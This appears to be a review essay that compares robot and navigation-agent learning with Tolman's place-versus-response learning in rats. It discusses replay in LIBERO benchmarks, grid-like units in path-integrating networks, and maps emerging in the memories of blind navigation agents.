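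In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. In one task, the robot had learned to pick up a bottle of salad dressing. When they moved the bottle, the arm went to the bottle's old position. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup, and when they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed on air. Replacing the instruction with gibberish such as "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed the movement.

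LIBERO-PRO also contains tests that change one thing at a time. The table gives success rates averaged over four groups of ten tasks. In *RageVLA*, Singh and Kanjilal (2026) collected the published scores for the first three models and added their own policy, also called RageVLA.

| Model | Objects look different | Instruction reworded | Objects swap places | New task in the same scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
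| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |
| RageVLA | 72% | 93% | 59% | 52% |

The older models do well in the first two columns, where the right movement is the same as in training, so a robot that replayed a demonstration would also do well. They nearly always fail in the last two columns, which require a different movement.

But the scores for new tasks may be misleadingly low. Singh and Kanjilal found that the benchmark's software reads the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. A robot tested this way receives the old instruction but is scored on the new task. It isn't clear which published scores this affects. In one independent rerun, π0.5 succeeded on 4% of new tasks with the old instruction and 26% with the correct one. The same flaw could inflate the scores for reworded instructions, since the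 robot might never have received the new wording. It doesn't affect the results for swapped objects, because the original instruction is still correct for those tests.

### Have the robots learned a place or a movement?

An arm that reaches for the bottle's old location may have learned a series of moves, or it may have learned a location that is now out of date. In the plus maze, a rat that returns to where the food used to be counts as a place learner. Moving the bottle therefore can't distinguish response learning from place learning, much as shortening Carr and Watson's alley couldn't.

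A better probe trial would keep the objects in place and start the arm in a different pose. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another extension of the benchmark, includes this change. An improved version of OpenVLA succeeded on 94%, 72% and 59% of attempts in three groups of tasks when the layout of the scene changed, but on only 40%, 25% and 25% when the robot's starting state changed. This suggests that the model depends heavily on making familiar movements from a familiar start. The evidence is not conclusive, because success rates don't show where the arm went, and an unfamiliar pose also changes the camera image.

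However, the movements are not open-loop. Singh and Kanjilal moved the target object by set distances and found that π0.5 succeeded on about 91% of attempts at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 9% at 28 cm and none at 35 cm. A gripper on a fixed course would have missed at 14 cm. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, mostly faulty sensors, confusing instructions and unreliable motors. When the software dropped some of the commands to the arm, which is roughly equivalent to sticky actions, the models kept about 70% of their normal success rate on average. When something blocked part of the camera's view, they kept only 33%, whereas a blocked camera would not affect an open-loop sequence.

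He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, offer an explanation that fits this mixture. They studied another common kind of robot policy, which produces a short series of movements by gradually removing noise from a random one. They trained it to pick up a cup with one demonstration at each of 30 positions. When they put the cup between those positions, the arm reproduced one of the nearby demonstrations almost exactly rather than blending them, which is what they expected from a policy that had generalized. Even when the camera showed a picture of a cat or a dog, the policy output a series of movements from its training.

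He and colleagues concluded that the policy works like a lookup table, and they built one to see whether it would do as well. The table finds the training image most similar to the current one and carries out the movements stored with it. For small sets of demonstrations, it matched the original policy while using about 0.3% of the policy's computing time. Because the robot takes a new image after each short series of movements, it can react to changes by switching to a different stored series. These reactions are tied to cues, but they can look quite adaptable as long as some stored movement is close enough. He and colleagues expect that policies trained on far more data may really generalize, so their result doesn't prove that π0.5 works the same way.

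Xu (2026), in *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle*, found a similar result for weight. When an object became heavier, most of the models tested lifted it much as before and dropped or misplaced it more often. The few that moved differently were reacting to the reworded instruction or the changed image that signaled the weight, and none slowed down for a heavier load as people do.

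### What makes robots follow the object

Some newer models still have this problem. The policy in *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) succeeds on 98.4% of the ordinary LIBERO tasks, but on only 8.8% when objects change position and 5.0% when the task changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) does much better, averaging 42% with swapped objects and 48% with changed instructions.

Singh and Kanjilal address the cause more directly, by ensuring that a fixed movement rarely works in training. They cut each human demonstration into segments, such as approaching an object or grasping it, and describe the gripper's path in each segment relative to that object. Then they move the object and its path together, and keep the new demonstration only if it succeeds in simulation. This gave them 132,610 demonstrations in which almost no object was in its original LIBERO position. Their policy also receives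 the positions of all detected objects.

To check that the policy uses those positions, they shuffled the list so that each object had another object's position, and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Replaying a demonstration would still have worked well there, so the policy must have been computing its movements from the listed positions. Singh and Kanjilal didn't test the varied layouts and the position list separately, so their experiments don't show whether the varied layouts alone are enough.

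Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used no demonstrations at all. They took a model that reasons in words before each movement and trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the task. It succeeded on 74.4% of ordinary LIBERO attempts, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. With swapped objects, it fell only to 57.5%, while π0.5 fell to 20.8%. On new tasks it scored 57.4%. (The 0.75% they cite for π0.5 on those tasks comes from the scores that may involve the wrong instruction.)

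Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because one system reasons about the task while the other imitates demonstrations. Their model did depend on reasoning, since its success on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell to 21.9% when they set it to think less before each move. But the two systems also differ in their underlying model, training and arm control, so the comparison doesn't show which of these differences protects against replay.

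### Poor cues and rare shortcuts

Robot benchmarks combine many conditions, so the effect of each is hard to see. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, varied only the visual cues. Their agents, which were small recurrent networks, searched a simulated square pool for an invisible platform near one corner. Each agent saw the color and distance of the walls ahead and started each episode at a random position and heading. An image classifier sorted the agents' paths into five types: stuck, circling, testing corners, indirect and direct.

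When each wall had its own color, almost all paths were direct by the end of training. When all the walls looked the same, the classifier labeled about a quarter of the paths as direct, a quarter as corner tests and half as circling. These agents used a single strategy, going from corner to corner until they hit the platform, and the label depended on how many corners they had to try. A quarter of their paths looked like place learning because the first guess was right, so the shape of a single path is not a good basis for inferring what an agent knows.

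With one small poster as the only landmark, agents mostly circled early in training and later switched to direct paths and corner tests. Some agents that succeeded early by circling seemed to come to rely on it. Circling got them the reward often enough, though more slowly than heading straight for the platform would have.

A second study, *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024), varied how often a shortcut was open by blocking it with a pink wall in some training episodes. All the agents quickly learned the long way around. By the end of training, agents that had found the shortcut open in 10% of episodes took it about half the time when it was open, and those that had found it open in 30% or more nearly always took it. Every agent had encountered the open shortcut in training, so this is not evidence that any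 of them could infer a new one. The result is similar to that for the rats that took a shortcut only if they had walked through it before.

Liu and Borisyuk also looked at how the networks represented the pink wall. Agents that saw it more often were quicker to develop units that responded to it, but using the wall to plan a route eventually produced stronger responses than seeing it often did. Units that responded to the agent's location appeared early and stabilized before the agents had learned to use the shortcut reliably, so an agent can have such units and still navigate inflexibly.

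### How far Tolman's list applies to machines

Tolman thought that brain damage, too few cues, too much repetition, and excessive motivation or frustration all produce narrow maps. Repetition has the clearest counterpart in machines. The Brute always starts from the same screen, and LIBERO supplies 50 demonstrations of each task in almost the same layout. But for machines, the similarity of the training episodes seems to matter, not their number. RageVLA trained on about 20 times as many demonstrations as LIBERO provides, yet it replays less because the layouts differ. In both of Liu and Borisyuk's mazes, more training generally made agents better at using cues or shortcuts, whereas overtrained rats switch from going to a place to repeating a turn.

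Poor cues hindered the agents in the water maze, as Tolman would have predicted, but with random starts they searched instead of following a fixed route. The robots fit Tolman's list less well. Their scenes are full of distinctive objects, which would favor place learning in rats, but the robots still replay movements. A distinctive scene may even make replay easier, because it identifies which stored movement to use.

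Brain damage reduces a rat's capacity, but it seems to have the opposite effect from reducing a network's capacity, because a network needs capacity to memorize. In a toy example by He and colleagues, a network with about 146 parameters gave erratic results after training on 20 points, while one with 9.5 million reproduced those points almost exactly and little else. Motivation has no good counterpart in networks, since a trained policy has no hunger that an experimenter could increase or satisfy.

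Tolman's list doesn't include noise, presumably because no rat can avoid it. A real animal never takes exactly the same step twice, so it needs some feedback to stay on course through a long maze. Only a simulated agent can make thousands of moves without feedback and still end up in the right place.

Packard and McGaugh's overtrained rats still knew where the food was, and they used that knowledge again when the researchers silenced the caudate nucleus. A robot that reaches for an empty spot might likewise have information about the bottle's current location but not use it. Researchers can't tell from success rates whether it does, so they have to look inside the network.

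## Do grid-like units show that a network has a map?

Researchers who look inside a navigating network often search for units that resemble the brain's place cells and grid cells. In the 1970s neuroscientists found place cells in the rat hippocampus, each of which fires when the animal is at one spot, or sometimes at several. In 2005 others reported grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular hexagonal lattice across an open floor, like the corners in a tiling of equal triangles. Many neuroscientists think both kinds of cell are part of the map Tolman proposed.

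In 2018 two teams found similar units in artificial networks. It is tempting to conclude that those networks had a map, but this conclusion combines three claims:

- Grid-like units appear when a network learns to keep track of its position.
- The units carry information about position.
- An agent uses the units to reach its goals.

Each claim could be true even if the next is false, and different experiments test each one. The grid-like units are part of a cognitive map only if the agent uses them to choose its actions.

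### How repeating lattices can point to a goal

A single grid cell fires in many places, so its activity alone is a poor guide to location. But grid cells come in groups called modules. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) explain in their review of grid-cell theories, *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, that all the lattices in a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another. Together, the cells in a module indicate where the animal is within one repeat of the pattern. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings, and combining their activity narrows down the location.

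An animal could also use the modules to work out the distance and direction to a remembered goal. As a one-dimensional example, suppose an agent in a 30-meter corridor has two modules, whose patterns repeat every 7 and every 10 meters. Each module indicates only the remainder after dividing the agent's position by that module's repeat distance. At 5 meters, both remainders are 5. The agent once found food at 23 meters and stored the remainders there, 2 and 3. Subtracting the current remainders from the stored ones gives −3 and −2.

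In the 7-meter module, a difference of −3 means that the goal is 3 meters back, or some multiple of 7 meters away from that point. The 10-meter module is ambiguous in the same way. The possibilities are:

- **7-meter module:** 3, 10, 17 or 24 meters back, or 4, 11, 18 or 25 meters ahead
- **10-meter module:** 2, 12 or 22 meters back, or 8, 18 or 28 meters ahead

Only 18 meters ahead is on both lists, so that is where the food is. The subtraction works for any two points in the corridor, even if the agent has never traveled between them. In two dimensions, an agent can do the same along the axes of the lattice. A code with a separate cell for each place doesn't allow this. The current location and the goal are represented by two different cells, so the agent has to learn in some other way how to get from one place to the other.

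Modules also make path integration easy, because a given step forward changes each remainder by the same amount wherever the agent is. Dorrell and Whittington consider this the main reason to have grid cells. Cells with irregularly scattered patches of activity would identify locations even better, but the brain would need a different rule for updating them at every location.

A straight line to the goal may run into a wall. Grid cells could represent where places are in space, but an agent would still need to find out which places connect.

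### A network trained to report its position

In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues at DeepMind first trained a network to do path integration, without goals or rewards. They simulated a rat wandering in a square arena 2.2 meters wide. At each step the network received the rat's speed and rate of turning. This input went to a recurrent layer of 128 units, which fed a second layer of 512 units. The second layer fed the outputs.

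The researchers used supervised training, giving the network the right answer at every step and adjusting its connections to reduce its error. The right answer was the activity of simulated place cells, each most active around its own fixed spot in the arena, and of simulated head-direction cells, each most active when the rat faced a particular way. After 15 seconds of wandering, the trained network's estimate of the rat's position was off by 16 cm on average, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network.

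Banino and colleagues then mapped where in the arena each unit in the 512-unit layer was active. They scored each map for hexagonal symmetry and compared the score with those they got after scattering the unit's patches of activity at random. By this standard, 129 units were grid-like. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, which is similar to the modules of grid cells in rats. Other units were active along walls or when the simulated rat faced a certain way. The researchers retrained the network 100 times from different random starting points, and on average 23% of the units were grid-like.

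These units depended on dropout, which silenced a random half of the layer at every training step. Dropout is a form of regularization, which discourages a network from relying too heavily on a few units or connections. Without such regularization, no grid-like units appeared. Banino and colleagues compared dropout to noise in the brain and concluded that grid-like units emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate".

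### Where the lattices come from

*Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cueva and Wei, 2018) trained a network of 100 recurrent units to report x and y coordinates, with added noise and a penalty on high activity. Some units became active in lattice patterns, and others in parallel bands or along walls. The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal ones, whereas rats' grid cells form hexagonal lattices even in square rooms.

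Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation for grid-like units in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, and Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) developed it in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*. They trained three kinds of network and found that the grid-like pattern depended on the shape of the place-cell responses that the network had to reproduce, and on whether the units' activity (or, in one kind of network, the connection weights) could be negative.

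| Target place cells | Negative values | Pattern in the trained units |
|---|---|---|
| Broad patch of activity | Allowed | Square lattice |
| Patch surrounded by a ring of inhibition | Allowed | Irregular patches |
| Patch surrounded by a ring of inhibition | Not allowed | Hexagonal lattice |

Their theory treats the problem as one of copying. Let P be a table of the target cells' activity at every point in the arena, and let g be a list of one unit's activity at the same points. The best g is the one that minimizes

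‖P − g gᵀP‖² + σ(g), with gᵀg = 1

Here g gᵀP is the best copy of the targets that the unit can produce by itself, and the first term measures its error. The penalty σ(g) is large when the unit's activity is negative.

The best patterns for copying place cells are evenly spaced waves across the arena. When the target place-cell activity has an inhibitory ring, waves of one particular length work best, and they work equally well in every direction. A unit can therefore combine them in any way, and the result usually looks irregular. The penalty on negative activity favors combining three waves at 60 degrees to one another, whose crests meet at the points of a hexagonal lattice. Broad targets require long waves. Only a few of these fit in the arena, mostly parallel to the walls, and together they form a square pattern.

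The formula has no term for movement, and one of the three kinds of network did no path integration yet formed the same patterns as the others. This is a serious problem for the idea that grids appear because a network has learned to keep track of its position.

### The dispute over chosen targets

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete made this objection in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate, varying the design, training settings and targets. Most networks learned to estimate their position to within 10 cm, but few developed grids, even though the researchers counted a network as a possible success if just one unit scored above a threshold. No grids formed in networks trained to output coordinates, or in networks whose target place cells had a simple bell-shaped patch of activity. Grids formed only when the targets had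 an inhibitory surround, and then only with some settings.

In one search over 1,086 training runs with such targets, only one produced grids as good as those from the most successful type of target. Two more runs with the same settings as that one, but different random starting points, did not. The width of the targets also determined the spacing of the grids, so the networks could not have predicted the spacing in real brains.

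Real place cells don't have an inhibitory surround. The patches where they fire also vary in size, and many cells have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on targets with these varied sizes and multiple patches, the networks still tracked position well but formed no grids. They concluded that if neuroscientists had not already discovered grid cells, such networks would almost certainly not have led anyone to predict them.

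Sorscher and colleagues published a reply, which Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) describe and dispute in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. By their account, its main points were that the theory already explained the critics' results, that modest changes in the width of the targets did not destroy the grids, and that bell-shaped targets could also produce grids with the right settings. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that Sorscher and colleagues had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, and that the grids were still very sensitive to width between 8 and 20 cm. They also found that the new code for bell-shaped targets produced square lattices, which disappeared when they reduced dropout or changed other training settings, although the network tracked its position as well as before.

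The critics are right that grids do not arise generically from path integration. A network can path-integrate very well without them, and the grids in these experiments depended on choices that path integration does not require. But path integration may still have something to do with grids. Dorrell and Whittington point out that needing particular settings is not a fatal flaw, since the brain might use them. They are more concerned that the place cells are unrealistic.

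They also find that hexagonal lattices can emerge in models that only have to encode position, but some of these lattices are rotated relative to others. When the model also has to path-integrate, the lattices share an orientation, as they do in a real grid-cell module.

Researchers can also replace the inhibitory surround with other constraints. In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2023) required that a step of a given length always change the network's activity by the same amount, whatever its direction. With this constraint, several types of network formed hexagonal grids from bell-shaped place cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, Schaeffer and colleagues later combined path integration with a similar constraint and a few others to train a network that formed several modules at once. Dorrell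 and Whittington conclude that grid cells are best explained as an accurate code for position that supports path integration and respects biological limits, such as non-negative firing rates.

It is also doubtful whether the units that Banino and colleagues found were grid-like. Sorscher and colleagues compared them with random noise blurred into smooth patches, and the units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than the noise did. Banino and colleagues had instead compared each unit with versions in which its own patches were scattered at random. That test was probably easier to pass, because the patches in blurred noise are spread fairly evenly and sometimes form a hexagonal pattern by chance. If the noise is the right comparison, the 129 units show only that the network developed smooth, patchy maps.

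### Which units keep track of position?

The 512-unit layer in Banino and colleagues' network must have carried information about position, because the network computed its outputs only from that layer. But this applies to the layer as a whole, and three quarters of its units were not grid-like. The layer also had no recurrent connections, so it could not carry a position estimate from one moment to the next. The recurrent layer before it had to do the path integration, and the grid-like units only expressed the result in another form.

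In the simpler networks that Sorscher and colleagues favored, the grid-like units are themselves recurrent and could do the path integration. However, Schøyen and colleagues found that in such networks, units active in parallel bands seem to do it instead. Dorrell and Whittington report that such a network can path-integrate without its grid-like units. They cite a later analysis by Chu and colleagues that explains why. The network splits two-dimensional movement into two one-dimensional problems, and a separate group of band-like units tracks movement along each direction. The network then builds grids from the bands because grids help it match its training targets.

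The brain seems to work differently. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment in which a genetic change in mice disrupted grid cells but left other position-sensitive cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. They call the difference between brains and trained networks an unsolved puzzle. For now, finding grid-like units in a network is not good evidence that those units track the network's position, even if grid cells track position in mice.

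A position code may also be tied to the training arena. Sorscher and colleagues removed a wall and let the simulated rat walk out. In networks trained with Banino and colleagues' method, the units' activity usually froze at its values at the edge. A network that Sorscher and colleagues trained with a penalty on large connection strengths kept tracking the rat's position well beyond the walls.

### An agent that receives the position code

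Banino and colleagues built their network into a larger agent that explored 3D environments, to test whether such a code helps an agent reach goals. The position network now received noisy signals about the agent's movement. About 5% of the time, it also received an estimate of the agent's location and heading from a separate network that processed camera images. In the position network's 256-unit layer, 21% of the units were grid-like by the researchers' standard.

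A second recurrent network, the policy network, chose the movements. Its inputs included the camera image and the current activity of the 256-unit layer, which Banino and colleagues call the grid code, although not all of the units are grid-like. Whenever the agent reached the goal, the software stored the grid code at that spot and supplied it to the policy network from then on. The policy network could therefore compare the code for the agent's current position with the code for the goal, as the vector calculation requires.

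In the simplest task, the agent searched a square arena for an unmarked goal. Each time it reached the goal, it received 10 points and reappeared at a random location. After finding the goal once, it usually went straight back, even from new starting points.

Banino and colleagues compared it with two other agents. One received the activity of simulated place and head-direction cells for its current location and the goal. This activity came directly from the simulator, so it had no errors. The other was a standard reinforcement learning agent with neither code. The table gives average points per episode. Episodes in the larger maze lasted more than twice as long, so the scores in that row can't be compared with the others.

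| Environment | Grid-code agent | Place-cell agent | Agent with neither code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square arena | 289 | 238 | 112 |
| Maze of rooms | 347 | 259 | 137 |
| Maze with doors that open and close | 284 | 91 | 49 |
| Maze of rooms, larger than in training | 367 | 176 | 219 |

A professional video game player scored 261 in the maze of rooms and 241 in the maze with doors after ten practice episodes in each.

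The place-cell control agent had better information about its location than the grid-code agent did, but still scored lower. Another control received the position network's place-cell estimates instead of its grid code, and it also did much worse than the grid-code agent. The form of the code therefore seems to matter as well as its accuracy. The result in the larger maze is surprising because the network on its own failed beyond its training arena, though the agent also had camera images, which may have helped.

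### Did the agent use the grid-like units?

Banino and colleagues also intervened on the goal code. They froze a trained agent's connections and let it reach the goal six times. Then they replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random location that the agent had visited. The agent went directly to that location and circled there, although the location had no goal.

This test is the best evidence that the agent used the code to choose where to go. The agent behaved like a rat searching the spot where a platform used to be, except that the researchers changed only the stored location and left the surroundings alone. Its behavior also fits the definition of place learning used for rats, because it could reach the location from wherever it was. But the false code replaced the activity of the whole layer, so the test doesn't show that the grid-like units in particular were responsible.

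In a second intervention, Banino and colleagues silenced a quarter of the units in the goal code and measured the agent's average score over 100 episodes. The agent scored 126.1 points when they silenced the units with the highest grid scores, and 152.5 when they silenced random units, sparing those most sensitive to head direction. Silencing units that had patchy activity without a grid pattern gave 151.7, almost the same as silencing random ones.

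The most grid-like units therefore contributed more than others, but the difference is only about 17%. Banino and colleagues suggest the difference is small because they trained this agent with a random fifth of the goal code silenced, so that it would learn to cope with damage. The test also doesn't isolate hexagonal symmetry. If the units are no more hexagonal than blurred noise, those with the highest scores may have mattered for another reason, such as having more evenly spread patches.

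The researchers also trained linear probes to read the distance and direction to the goal from the policy network. The probes did better with the grid-code agent than with the place-cell agent, and the agent tended to head for the goal more accurately when the probes' errors were smaller. The policy network seems to have computed something like a vector to the goal. No experiment showed that it did so by comparing remainders, as in the corridor example, and a network can learn many ways to turn two smooth position codes into a direction.

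### Shortcuts the agent had never taken

Banino and colleagues also gave the agent two shortcut tests, with its connections frozen. The first was a version of Tolman's sunburst maze with five parallel corridors between the start and the goal. At first, only the corridor at one end was open. After the agent had reached the goal once, all five opened, and it preferred the ones that led most directly to the goal. It averaged 124 points, compared with 61 for the place-cell agent and 60 for the agent with neither code.

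In the other maze, each side had three corridors. The shortest one stayed closed at both ends throughout training, so the agents could not enter it or see inside. The grid-code and place-cell agents did about equally well in training. When the researchers opened the short corridor, the grid-code agent began to use it, while the place-cell agent kept to the longer route it had learned.

This test is stricter than the one in which rats took a shortcut only if they had walked through it before. The result supports the view that the agent used the direction of the goal and not just a remembered route. Still, both kinds of training had included doors that opened and closed at random, so the agent had plenty of practice at trying newly opened routes, and only the particular corridor was new.

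### The researchers supplied the position targets

The agent meets a reasonable standard for having a map of its arena. It represented where it was and where the goal was, and changing the stored goal changed where it went. But the agent did not learn this map from reward, which only taught the policy network to use the information it received. Banino and colleagues trained the position network to reproduce place-cell activity they specified in advance, and no learning signal passed to it from the policy network. They also designed the software to store the goal code at the right moment.

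They had a biological reason for this design, since place and head-direction cells appear in rat pups before mature grid cells do. It is a sensible model of how a brain might use a position code. But most artificial agents receive no such targets, and researchers have to leave them out to test whether reward alone can produce a map.

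## Can an agent trained only to reach goals build a map in its memory?

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to reach goals in 483 scenes scanned from real buildings, then tested it in 18 scenes it had never entered. They did not train it to predict its position or include anything else that might push it toward building a map. Each episode began at a random spot with a goal such as "5 meters north and 2 meters west of here". The agent could step forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees, or stop to signal that it had arrived.

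The agents had no camera and no sense of touch. At each step they received the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, all measured from the starting point. The software calculated the position exactly, so the agents didn't have to do path integration. They received no information about walls. The coordinates reset in every episode, so "3 meters north" was a different spot each time, and the agents could not tell which house they were in.

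During training, the agent earned reward for each step that shortened its walking distance to the goal, plus a bonus for stopping there. The simulator needed the floor plan to calculate that distance, so the reward was more informative than food at the end of a maze. But the agent never received the reward as an input, and its memory was empty at the start of each episode, so it could learn the layout of a new house only by walking around.

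### Finding a way around invisible walls

The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of test episodes. Wijmans and colleagues also measured path efficiency, the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the agent's path. Failed episodes scored zero. The average was 62.9%.

For comparison, the researchers programmed a wall-following algorithm, which heads straight for the goal until it hits a wall and then follows the wall. Its main difficulty is deciding whether to go left or right, so they gave it the correct choice every time. It always reached the goal, but its path efficiency was only 46.0%. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, achieved 83.0%.

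The blind agents also learned to follow walls. They had no collision sensor, but they could infer a collision when a step forward moved them less than it should have. A linear probe on an agent's memory detected with 98% accuracy whether its last move had ended in a collision. Ten of the memory's 3,072 values were enough for 96% accuracy.

An agent could remember its last collision without having a map, so the researchers tested how far back its memory mattered by limiting it to its most recent observations. With only the current observation, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance improved with longer memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or some 89 meters of walking. Cutting off the memory puts an agent in conditions it never trained in, which could exaggerate the effect, but agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than agents with no limit.

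### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues then borrowed an idea from a 1973 experiment in which a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps. In the artificial version, one agent walked from a start to a goal. The researchers copied its final memory into a second agent with the same design and sent that agent from the same start to the same goal. They had trained the second agent separately to use such memories, without changing the first, so the first agent had no incentive to store anything for the second.

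The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first, so having the first agent's memory helped about as much as having a depth camera. The memory was equally useful for the trip from the goal back to the start. This is hard to explain if the memory held only a series of moves, since the second agent would have had to reverse their order and work out the opposite turns.

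The researchers used two control memories to test how much of the gain came from what the first agent had learned to store. One was empty, and the other came from an untrained network that they had led along the first agent's path. Second agents with either control scored about 72% for efficiency, 13 points below those with the trained agent's memory but 9 points above the first agent. Some of that 9-point difference arises because the researchers left out the episodes in which the first agent had failed. Without those failures, the first agent would have averaged about 66%. The 13-point difference is therefore a fairer measure of the memory's value than the full 22 points.

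The second agent saved distance mainly by skipping detours. Wijmans and colleagues examined 216 episodes by hand and found that in 62% of them the first agent made at least one excursion, walking in a rough loop. The average excursion took 101 steps. The second agent cut out most of these and sometimes crossed floor that the first agent had not, for example by walking diagonally across a room instead of along two of its walls. But it usually stayed close to the first agent's route. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average only 32 cm from the first agent's, or 55 cm on the reverse trip. This looks more like one of Tolman's strip-maps, with the loops removed and the corners cut, than like a plan of the whole house.

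The researchers tested for a floor plan more directly by training a separate network to draw one from the memory, covering the area within 2.5 meters of the agent's path. On average, the drawings overlapped the real plans by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for drawings from the untrained network's memory. When an agent had walked along one wall, the drawing often included a parallel wall that the agent had never touched, as in a corridor. The drawing network had learned what houses usually look like, so it may have filled in much of this detail itself.

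Other networks predicted the agent's earlier positions in the episode from its memory. Their errors were larger for positions on excursions, which suggests that the agent had largely forgotten these detours. This helps explain why the second agent skipped them. It also means that the memory held more about places that had mattered for the current goal, unlike the memory of Tolman and Honzik's rats, which learned a maze before they had any reason to.

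These experiments show that the memory contained spatial information that a similar network could use. They don't fully show that the first agent used this information for its own decisions, because it never made a second trip. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Jin and Jia (2025) trained a recurrent agent with only sparse rewards in randomly generated mazes, then disturbed the activity patterns most closely related to its behavior. The agent then navigated much worse. But damaging stored responses would also make an agent navigate worse. Replacing the goal code in Banino and colleagues' agent was a stronger test, because it sent the agent to a particular new place.

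Wijmans and colleagues qualify their use of the word "map". One influential definition requires an animal to reach a goal from any starting point without being told where that point is, and their agents always received their position. But the transplanted memory meets the broader definition of a cognitive map, at least for the area around the first agent's route.

### Maps disappear when the task gets easier

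The same type of agent learned something quite different when the researchers trained it in a single house, with coordinates fixed to the building. They ran this experiment separately in three houses. The agents succeeded in 100% of training episodes, took nearly the shortest possible paths, and did not follow walls, but they succeeded in 0% of episodes in new houses.

In a single house with fixed coordinates, the agent's position and goal are enough to determine the best move, so the network can store everything it needs in its connections and gains nothing from its memory. Those connections might hold a map of the house or a list of which way to go from each position toward each goal, like the table that got the Q-learner through the plus maze. Closing a door on a familiar route would help distinguish the two, but the researchers didn't try this. Either way, the agent had not learned to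 find its way around an unfamiliar building.

Both experiments used the same network and reward, and differed only in the variety of houses and the coordinate system. An agent's design therefore doesn't determine whether it will map its surroundings as it moves. Restle had concluded much the same about rats in the dispute between place and response learning.

Wijmans and colleagues also looked for maps in agents with a depth camera. They couldn't repeat the memory transplant because these agents already took nearly the shortest path, which left a second agent little room to improve. They did try to draw floor plans from the memory, with mixed results. The trained agent's memory did slightly worse than an untrained network's on the overlap measure (40.1% against 42.9%), but better on a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked floor (61.8% against 53.1%). The researchers found no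 convincing evidence that sighted agents store such maps.

"Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents" conjectures that for maps to emerge, the learning problem "must not admit 'trivial' solutions". An agent that can see a wall doesn't have to remember it, and an agent that has only ever been in one house doesn't need to explore. A blind agent in an unfamiliar house can't rely on sight or habit. The lack of cues seems to have forced the agents to build maps, whereas Tolman thought that too few cues lead to narrow maps. The agents could build them only because they always knew exactly where they were, unlike a rat in a bare room.

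The conjecture is plausible, and it explains both the one-house result and the result with sighted agents. But the comparison with sighted agents doesn't test it cleanly, because those agents had a different network and different training data, and the method could detect only a detailed floor plan. An agent that sees the walls around it might need to remember only which rooms connect, and Wijmans and colleagues note that their method could have missed this kind of map.

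Other researchers have found some spatial knowledge in sighted agents. Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022), in *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, could read from agents' internal activity which nearby locations were reachable and how far the agents had come from the start. Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, found that a physical robot's memory held information about the structure of the scene and the area it had explored. So sighted agents can also remember space, though sight may remove their need for a detailed map.

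If the conjecture is right, researchers should be able to produce a map by taking sight away at the right moment. *Learning with a Mole* (2023) describes such a method. A sighted agent builds a memory, and a blind helper has to navigate with that memory alone. Because training adjusts the memory so that the helper succeeds, the memory must hold whatever the helper needs to avoid obstacles it can't see.

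### A transformer that looks back at its own exploration

A recurrent network must compress its experience into a fixed-size state, which may be one reason the blind agents forgot their detours. A transformer can store each step separately and retrieve any of them later. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) gave a small transformer a record of another agent's wandering through an environment. Each entry held a location, a move, the next location and any reward. The transformer then had to choose moves toward the reward from a given starting point.

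The agent learned from examples of the best move in many practice environments, rather than from reward. Training adjusted its connections to reproduce those moves. During the tests its connections stayed fixed, so it had to rely on the record. Each location was represented by a list of ten random numbers that stood for what the place looked like, with no coordinates. These lists were new in every environment.

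Some of the environments were open grids of 5 by 5 squares. The transformer performed almost as well as possible with a record that contained the reward just once. When the record showed only a roundabout path to the reward, the transformer took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, often through squares missing from the record. An agent choosing moves at random took a shortcut in 2%. The transformer's shortcuts were real, but every grid had the same shape, so it could learn in training how the squares fit together. In a new grid, it only had to work out which square was which and where the reward was.

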